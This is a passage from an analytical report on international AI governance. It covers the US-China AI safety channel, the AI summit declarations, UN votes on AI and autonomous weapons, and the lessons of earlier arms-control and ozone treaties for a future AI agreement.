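The accord also affects the talks with China, because American negotiators cannot promise that companies will report every serious incident if reporting is voluntary. A law requiring reports would make the promise more credible, but it would be the kind of regulation that Trump says he opposes.

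### Fear, trade, votes or show

Shared fear best explains why Washington changed its position. The administration ignored AI talks in 2025 but proposed an alert system in 2026, after Mythos and the intrusions had given it specific dangers to worry about. Fear also explains why China accepted the proposal without getting any relief from the chip controls, which it had raised in Geneva. It explains less well why the channel had not opened by mid-November, since two governments that expected an accidental attack at any moment should have been able to assign staff and exchange telephone numbers in seven weeks.

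A second possibility is that China treated the AI talks as part of a larger bargain. CSIS wrote after the May summit that Beijing had economic problems at home and wanted to prolong the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. This fits the choice of negotiators and the longer truce. But if China agreed to the dialogue to avoid new chip controls, that effort failed within two months. Its leaders went ahead with the summit anyway, either because they still valued the trade truce or because they thought the AI talks were worthwhile in themselves.

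Domestic politics may partly explain the timing on the American side. Trump hosted Xi and signed the accord with AI companies in the weeks before the midterm elections of November 2026, after polls had shown that most Americans wanted safety rules. His party then lost heavily, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). He still went to Shenzhen and discussed AI there, so winning that election cannot have been his only reason. The loss may have given him a new reason to meet Xi, since further Chinese farm purchases would help him in agricultural states, but that would not explain why he discussed AI.

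Both governments may have wanted to look responsible without giving anything up. This fits the vague definition of an incident, the unwritten military promise and the absence of any limit on development. It also fits the way they treated the summits. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the September meeting produced no major breakthroughs. A new dialogue is convenient to announce at such a meeting. In July, sources told Patrick that the United States had cut back the G20's agenda and saw Miami mainly as a setting for the two leaders (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

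But talking about AI would have been just as easy in 2025, when Trump's team did not pursue it. That ease can explain why the agreement was so weak, but not why it came when it did. Something had made talking more valuable, most likely the new model and the intrusions. Both governments were apparently worried enough about security to want information about each other's accidents, but their desire to stay ahead or catch up kept them from accepting limits.

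Trump's confidence in the American lead may have made even this much possible. Chan thinks that confidence gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. If so, the talks could become harder to sustain as Chinese models improve, even though more systems might then cause an accident.

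## Signatures, votes and laws across the wider group of states

Only the United States and China can each offer to limit their frontier AI development in exchange for the other doing the same. Other governments mostly take part in AI governance by signing declarations, voting at the United Nations and passing their own laws. These acts can be counted, but most of the texts are not binding.

### What a signature or vote reveals

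A signature shows that a government was willing to put its name to a text, but not that it will do what the text recommends. Suppose half of governments intend to follow a declaration, and 90% of them sign it, as do 80% of the others because signing has no downside. A signature then raises the probability that a government intends to follow the declaration from 50% to only 53%, while a refusal lowers it to 33%. Refusals are therefore often more informative, although a government may refuse a whole text because of one sentence.

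UN votes have the same weakness. An abstention is especially hard to interpret, because it may come from indifference, disagreement or a wish not to offend either of two powerful partners. Domestic laws are better evidence, since companies have to comply with them and the government has to enforce them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four large AI summits between 2023 and 2026 produced declarations, and the subject changed considerably along the way.

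| Summit | Main subject of the text | Who signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Most developing countries, which Britain had not invited |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | 62 countries | The United States and Britain |
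| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, growth and trust | 86 countries and two international organisations at first | None among the leading AI powers |

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the Bletchley declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration also described AI's "enormous global opportunities", and Natorski finds this pairing of risk and opportunity in almost every international text on AI. A mention of benefits therefore doesn't show that governments at a summit have lost interest in the dangers, which is better judged by what they agree to do.

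In a statement at the Seoul summit, states agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. China attended but did not sign.

The Paris summit drew over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, compared with 100 participants from 30 mostly advanced countries at Bletchley, according to GIGA (2025), a German institute for the study of world regions. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. In his speech there, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

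Britain said it refused to sign because the text did too little about security, while the United States said it feared limits on its industry. Britain's explanation became less convincing a year later, when it signed a declaration in New Delhi that did no more for national security. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the United States in 2025.

ThePrint (2026) lists both countries among the New Delhi signatories, along with China and Russia. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the text contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Fortune (2026) put the summit's financial boost at $200 billion. Vikaspedia, an Indian reference site, reports that the number of endorsing countries and organisations later reached 91.

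The agenda's clear shift towards investment does not mean that governments had stopped worrying, because the hosts and guests had also changed. At a summit of 30 technologically advanced countries, governments will discuss frontier models. When dozens of developing countries attend, they will also discuss who gets to use those models. The near-universal support at New Delhi mainly shows that both frontier states can support a declaration if it requires nothing difficult of either.

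### Why 118 countries had joined nothing

In the UN's 2024 count of seven major AI governance initiatives, 118 of the 193 member states had joined none. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, but this is less striking because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7's own ministers.

Lack of interest is a poor explanation for why 118 countries had joined none of the seven initiatives, because many of the same governments take part when the forum is open to them. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Only 75 countries had joined any of the initiatives, so at least 91 of those 166 had joined none.

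Lack of an invitation explains more of the missing signatures. The G7 and the OECD choose their members, and Britain chose the guests at Bletchley. When France and India invited more countries to their summits, the number of signatories rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to 62 in France and 86 in India.

Countries that are invited to take part still have to pay for staff. A country can send its existing UN ambassador to vote, but regular work on AI requires specialists who can read technical drafts and attend meetings for years. Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. When Zambia abstained on a UN draft about AI in November 2026, it objected that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next UN dialogue (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after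 divided vote*, 2026).

Many signatures are thus missing because states were not invited, and lack of capacity probably explains why so few countries do sustained work. Poorer states also have different priorities. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) write in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that many low- and middle-income countries see AI governance as part of a larger effort to use AI for development. A health ministry that cannot afford AI tools has little reason to send its best official to a meeting on testing frontier models.

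### The UN panel and a divided vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all member states can take part. Although neither can impose rules, the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Only Paraguay also voted against.

The United States continued to oppose a UN role at the Security Council that September. CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation on safety. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. China therefore used the same debate to defend limits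 on safety grounds and to attack the American lead. The two governments agreed that same week to set up their own AI dialogue, so the United States was still willing to discuss the dangers outside the UN.

In November, Russia proposed a resolution on the panel and the dialogue to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The draft excluded military AI. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the draft called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against monopoly by a few companies and states.

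The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions and EconoTimes reports 47, but on either count fewer than half of the states that took part voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

| State or group | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
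| European Union | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process |
| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedure |
| Mexico | In favour | Wanted respect for the mandates of the panel and the dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funding for poorer countries to participate |

None of these reasons concerns a danger from AI. By the content test, the draft was about access and influence, and Russia had an economic reason to want both. GIGA notes that sanctions and a shortage of computing power have held back the country's AI industry. Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions, but the European and Canadian objections about procedure may have been sincere, since the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue their mandates. The vote is weak evidence that governments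 that opposed the draft are against sharing AI, or that those that supported it trust Russia.

### Votes on weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons are a clearer test of security motives, because a limit on them would restrict what armies can do. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially harmful arms. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. If each party had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time.

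Russian and American objections have blocked binding rules there. According to the Arms Control Association, supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Three votes followed in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. WILPF UK, a women's peace organisation, reports the result of the first in *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) give the results of the next two.

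| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Support then rose again to 163 states, apparently in the 2026 vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The totals have barely changed, but the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, joined Russia in opposing the third.

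In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed to start negotiating rules. At a conference in Geneva in November, around 100 countries supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the conference left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

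Most of the states that voted in favour build few advanced weapons, so they would give up little under a ban and would gain protection from better-armed neighbours. The large majorities therefore do not prove that states are willing to make sacrifices. The states that refuse have the most to give up. Their refusal is consistent with racing for security, since they want to remain free to develop weapons that a rival might also develop.

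In 2023 the United States launched a voluntary Political Declaration on military AI, which calls on armed forces to test their AI systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch the systems off. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed later that year left this out.

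The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at the first summit in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Support from these two frontier states fell as the texts became more specific, although the change of American president also played a part.

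In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 110 states in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it, even though the United States had already agreed with China that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers generally resist any attempt by other states to set rules for their arsenals, and the agreement with China, unlike the resolution, gave the other 191 UN members no say.

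### How South Korea, Singapore and India keep their options open

Some countries have enough technology to matter to both frontier states, but not enough to ignore either one. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls them technological swing states and describes how three of them combine protection, access and independence.

| Country | Security | Access | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Alliance with the United States | Chinese customers and American chip-making equipment | A large state fund and AI models from domestic companies |
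| Singapore | Separate partnerships with several powers, for example on cybersecurity | American data centres and business from both sides | Its own governance framework, which companies elsewhere can adopt |
| India | Technology partnerships with the United States and its allies | Semiconductor cooperation and foreign investment | Public digital systems and leadership among developing countries |

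South Korea's position is the most constrained. It makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, and in 2024 more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China. American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, which depend on American equipment. Korea's importance to the chip industry helped its government obtain waivers that let the two companies keep supplying those factories. Tran considers the waivers a successful use of delay, because they gave Korea time to adjust its investments before choosing a side. But in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers.

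Singapore can change partners more easily because its strengths are in data networks, cybersecurity and regulation rather than in factories, which take years to move. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has revised it since. Tran argues that such rules gain influence because nobody can fully inspect how a frontier model reasons, so buyers have to rely on audits and certificates from someone they trust. Singapore also benefits commercially. GIGA reports that it is a favoured destination for Chinese AI start-ups that want to avoid American sanctions.

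India has steered international discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, first as host of the G20 in 2023 and later at the New Delhi summit. It also voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

A state can support both American and Russian initiatives on AI, as India did in 2026. It signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and in November it voted for Russia's draft UN resolution on AI, which the United States opposed, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The two decisions are compatible if India wants American technology but also wants to stop American companies from controlling access to it.

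Tran cautions that the three governments may not have planned these strategies. The pattern could come from separate ministries pursuing their own interests. It is also easier to show that such countries avoid choosing sides than that they change what the frontier states do. India put development on the agenda but did not get a binding commitment from either frontier state.

For these countries, separating economic from security motives is often unhelpful. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that governments outside the two frontier states should look for weak points in their own supply of chips, data and models instead of thinking of AI as an arms race. A government that pays for a domestic language model because it fears the US will cut off access is protecting itself against coercion, even if no army is involved. The same spending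 also helps local companies, which may be why it is popular.

### What China and the United States offer

Both frontier states present themselves as generous suppliers. Each backed the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and Kerry and colleagues see the resolutions partly as attempts to win influence in developing countries. China's resolution called on other states to help developing countries gain access to AI, and 140 countries supported it, according to Vedomosti.

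China's most useful offer so far is probably its open models. According to GIGA, people in Africa use DeepSeek-R1 in education and farming. China has also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose writers came mainly from Chinese institutions, supports a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls and "technological blockades".

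The drawbacks of this help are mostly political. Countries that join Chinese initiatives strengthen China's case against American controls, and they may come to depend on Chinese equipment. The Bennett School essay notes that China's earlier infrastructure projects already give it leverage over many African and Central Asian economies. China also sells surveillance technology to countries including Zimbabwe, so some of what it offers helps recipient governments protect their hold on power.

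The United States offers better chips and models but sets stricter conditions. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced AI chips and put South Korea in the most trusted one. The Trump administration scrapped the tiers that May and now promotes packages of American chips, software and cloud services to its partners. Both administrations wanted recipients to keep the technology away from China. Recipients lose some Chinese business as a result, and they become more dependent on American suppliers.

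*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares such offers to foreign aid, which donors have long used to compete for influence. It suggests that countries such as India, with its huge market for AI companies, could bargain for better terms on behalf of others. But India's market helps India more than it helps Zambia, and India may prefer to bargain for itself.

Neither frontier state seems to make its main offers conditional on the recipient testing models or restricting dangerous ones. The American conditions concern China, and the Chinese conditions concern diplomatic support and sales. These offers are therefore poor examples of sharing benefits in return for safety rules. Accepting one shows that a country wants the technology and can tolerate the supplier's terms, but it is almost no evidence of whether the country fears AI.

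### Why Europe delayed its own law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, went further than any declaration. Some of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to choose job applicants or banks use to judge borrowers. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026.

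In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties, as part of a package to reduce bureaucracy and help European companies compete. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU adopted the delay in 2026, and the duties will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Companies had warned of economic damage for years. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16% said they were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad. Start-ups that want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate such plans, and considering a move does not commit them to it. Still, the threat influenced governments already worried about falling behind the United States and China.

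The missing standards were a real problem, since a company cannot easily comply with a rule that nobody has spelled out. The Commission could have justified the delay on administrative grounds alone, but it also appealed to competitiveness and put the delay in a package about business costs. This makes the delay one of the better-documented cases of economic reasons changing a safety law.

The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is weaker evidence about national security, because those duties mainly protect workers, borrowers, patients and other individuals from faulty or unfair systems, and the Act exempts military uses. The EU did not postpone its separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. These duties require developers to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. European governments gave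 up some protection for individuals to reduce costs for their companies, but did not delay the rules on frontier AI, which fell mostly on American and Chinese developers.

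## What moved states to join earlier arms and environmental treaties

Most AI agreements so far have required little of their signatories. Some older arms and environmental treaties required states to give up weapons, admit foreign inspectors to factories or phase out chemicals that their industries used. States' reasons for joining those treaties are evidence about what might bring them into a demanding agreement on AI.

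### What five treaties can show

Researchers who compare treaties look for conditions that were present when states agreed and absent when they did not. But there are few treaties and many possible conditions. If a researcher examines five cases and 20 conditions, and each condition is as likely as not to be present in any case, there is about a 47% chance that at least one condition will match the outcomes perfectly by luck.

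People can also easily choose a case that fits their conclusion. Advocates of AI inspections can cite chemical weapons, which nearly every state has agreed to ban, while sceptics can cite anti-satellite weapons, which American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed to limit three times between 1978 and 1989.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, warn that the early talks on nuclear weapons are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore focus more on how officials reasoned than on the outcome. The same approach suits the five cases here, which are familiar examples rather than a random sample.

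### The Baruch Plan and the limits of shared fear

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the US at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would surrender its bombs only at the end of the process.

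Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy them within three months. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history.

The American and Soviet plans for controlling atomic weapons put inspection and disarmament in opposite orders, and each order put one side at risk. Baruch's plan, the American one, began with a survey of Soviet resources. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that this required Moscow to reveal its only two cards, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress. The United States could then have left the agreement and kept its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Soviet one, the United States would have lost its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

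Fear of the bomb was widespread and sincere. After Hiroshima, many scientists and officials expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. But American leaders also relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, since they had sent most of their army home. Many expected the American monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

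According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US government had given up hope of agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

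Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes could each have produced it, so the case cannot show whether better inspections or a fairer order of steps would have saved the plan. Two governments that both fear a technology can still fail to agree, as happened here, when each is more afraid of being without it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less of the nuclear powers than of other members. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other members agreed never to acquire any and accepted safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and accounts for nuclear material. They also gained a right to civilian nuclear technology.

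The United States and the Soviet Union had a strong security motive for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because every new nuclear state would have made their own position more dangerous. Other states gained some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry. But they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

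Allies of the United States could forgo nuclear weapons more easily because American forces protected them, and the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, when its foreign suppliers were making reactor sales and loans conditional on ratification. It still tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and gave up only after American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance. The economic and security causes of its decision are impossible to separate.

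Statistical research supports the view that pressure mattered. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found in 2014 that American sanctions had rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way. But after the United States made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on it for trade or protection no longer started such programmes.

The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because states that did not want nuclear weapons were the most willing to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that membership made a weapons programme less likely. Their result depends on how well they estimated each state's prior willingness to join, which nobody can observe directly.

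The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have partly undermined its own purpose by promising members help with civilian nuclear technology. Fuhrmann reported in 2009 that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in 2014 for the IAEA's technical assistance with nuclear fuel. Matthew Kroenig objected that the danger comes from a few sensitive kinds of help, such as supplying plants that can make bomb material, and not from civilian cooperation in general. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a government that secretly wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help.

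If Kroenig is right in this dispute, states with frontier AI could safely share most of its benefits and withhold a few. They could offer access through a controlled online service, much as they might supply reactor fuel, and withhold copies of frontier models, much as they might withhold the plants that make the fuel.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

States joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 although it offered almost no reward and had no inspections. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 because it had nuclear weapons for deterrence and officials did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. Most other states had no biological weapons, so joining required almost nothing of them.

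The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from making biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that a secret Soviet programme employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991 and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its full extent from two scientists who defected, in 1989 and 1992. The convention now has 187 members, so states will sign a treaty without verification, but such a treaty does little to stop a state that is determined to cheat.

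In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In their case study, Wasil and colleagues say American officials thought the inspections were too weak to catch cheating, but in their list of lessons they attribute the rejection to concern about companies' proprietary information. Belfield also stresses commercial secrecy, noting that American drug companies had lobbied against a protocol during the 1990s.

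These explanations lead to opposite advice. If the inspections were too weak, an AI treaty needs stronger ones, but if they threatened trade secrets, it may need lighter ones. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, made both complaints in 2001. He may have been describing a real dilemma, in which inspections strict enough to work would expose too much. He may also have been defending a decision his government had made for other reasons, since the new Bush administration was sceptical of several arms treaties.

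### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has both inspections and penalties for states that stay out. Inspectors regularly visit chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, which can begin 12 hours after notice. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The convention has 193 members.

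The United States and Russia, which had inherited the Soviet stock, lost less military power by giving up their chemical weapons than the size of their stocks suggests. Both had nuclear weapons, and much of the American chemical stock was old. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s had reminded them that weaker states could use such weapons.

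Trade restrictions gave American chemical companies a reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, and the industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The industry had also helped design inspections that protected its trade secrets. The US Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

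American drug companies opposed inspections for biological weapons, while chemical companies accepted them for chemical weapons. The trade penalty probably explains part of the difference, because a drug company would have lost no foreign customers if the biological protocol failed. Checking a chemical plant for a listed substance may also be easier than judging the purpose of a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines.

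The threat of force can also move a state to join a treaty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a nerve gas attack near Damascus. Syria kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights under the treaty. Russia protected it from punishment by the UN Security Council.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong inspection powers, including challenge inspections, were crucial to the success of arms treaties. This is open to dispute. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the power to request one could only have worked as a deterrent. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Inspections helped, but governments also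 relied on spies, defectors and dissidents.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. The treaty is a good test of whether states will restrict a profitable technology before they are sure how dangerous it is. Scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but had not firmly established its cause when governments signed.

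The United States had good reason to act even alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. If no other country had acted, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. In the terms Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI, the United States was a privileged group of one, meaning that it stood to gain enough to justify acting without others.

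Companies became less hostile to limits on CFCs once they could expect to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It was developing substitutes that would sell for more, and a global limit would also apply to its competitors.

Poorer countries had less reason to join the Montreal Protocol, because they had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. In 1990 richer members added a $160 million fund to help pay for the change, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. Both did within two years. Since the trade restrictions applied at the same time, it is not known how much the fund influenced their decisions.

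### What brought in the great powers

In the four treaties that succeeded, the United States and other powerful states joined mostly to reduce a danger to themselves, and nobody had to pay them. They also kept what they valued most. The NPT let them keep their nuclear weapons, the biological and chemical treaties covered weapons they could do without, and substitutes for CFCs were being developed. The failed Baruch Plan would have taken away the weapon that American leaders considered decisive and stopped the Soviet Union from getting it.

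Economic interests made it easier or harder for the great powers to act on their security motives for joining, though they did not create those motives. The chemical industry's fear of losing exports helped the Chemical Weapons Convention through the US Senate, while drug companies' fear of exposing trade secrets worked against the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention.

This suggests that the two frontier AI states are more likely to agree to limit specific dangers than general capability. Neither government needs AI that helps amateurs make pathogens, so giving it up would be like giving up biological weapons. A limit on the most capable models would be closer to the Baruch Plan, because both governments expect those models to bring military and economic power.

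### What brought in other states

Less powerful states joined for a wider mix of reasons, including protection by an ally, access to trade or technology, money, and threats. Many neither had the banned weapons nor planned to build them, so they needed little persuasion. This is probably why the Biological Weapons Convention attracted many members even though it offered few rewards.

Rewards and penalties mattered most when joining required a real sacrifice. China and India had growing demand for refrigerators, and South Korea had a dangerous neighbour and an interest in nuclear weapons. A country without frontier developers might need no reward to join an AI treaty that only required it to oppose dangerous models. If the treaty also required it to do without cheap open models, or to inspect its data centres, the country could reasonably ask for something in return.

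### AI bodies modelled on older ones

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. One would assess the evidence, as the United Nations' climate panel does, and another would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance. A third would share access to advanced AI, and the fourth would conduct joint safety research. Restricting trade in AI products with uncertified countries has a precedent in aviation, where states can refuse flights from countries that do not meet international standards.

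Belfield follows the nuclear model more closely. He proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would serve the same function as the NPT. Members would sell advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a state could not easily stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

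The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. By Belfield's count, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive items that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Fewer than one in 400,000 computer chips is an advanced AI chip, so a registry could ignore almost every ordinary device.

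The proposal has two weaknesses as a way to restrain the frontier states. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave out China, whereas the NPT depended on agreement between Washington and Moscow. China is also trying to build its own chips and has been ordering few of the American ones it is allowed to buy, so an offer of chips might not persuade it. The scheme could work better on other countries, though Belfield admits they might resent it as a division between countries that are allowed to have a technology and countries that are not.

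Belfield finds the IAEA's gradual growth encouraging. The agency began in 1957 with limited safeguards and had no model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. In reply to critics who call it a failure, he cites assessments that it has been remarkably successful. But its safeguards grew after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, and while the superpowers were pressing other states to accept the NPT. It is far from clear that a modest AI agency would gain similar powers without such a crisis or pressure.

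### Where the comparisons break down

| Feature of AI | Closest earlier case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Private developers | Chemical companies and CFC producers | Chemical weapons were not the chemical industry's business, but frontier models are the main product of some AI companies |
| Large civilian value | CFCs and industrial chemicals | Users could replace CFCs, but a safe substitute for a general-purpose model might have the same dangerous abilities |
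| Software that can be copied | Pathogens, which can multiply from a small sample | A model can cross a border in a data transfer, with no sample to seize |
| Uncertain danger | Ozone loss in 1987 | Scientists could measure ozone, but there is no single measure of the danger from AI |
| Chips that can be counted | Uranium and the equipment for enriching it | Developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability |

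The nuclear comparison is strongest for chips and large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. Belfield cites an estimate that a frontier training run in 2030 could need as much electricity as a city of a million people. He acknowledges that this assumes the best models will keep needing more computing power, and says his proposals would be much less attractive if that changed.

Even if he is right about the frontier, older abilities get cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and many more groups could afford it. Chip controls could delay this spread, but to prevent it they would have to cover ever smaller purchases. If someone published the model, others would not need to train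 it.

AI is also harder to inspect. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or factories, which helps explain why so many states allow it. Armies and companies use AI for many purposes, so an inspector who could examine a country's models might learn about most of those uses. Counting chips avoids some of the risk of exposing secrets, but it does not show whether a data centre is being used to design medicines or weapons.

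Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it can retaliate, while there is no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on limits when both had enough weapons to retaliate. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable reason to decide that its AI is capable enough.

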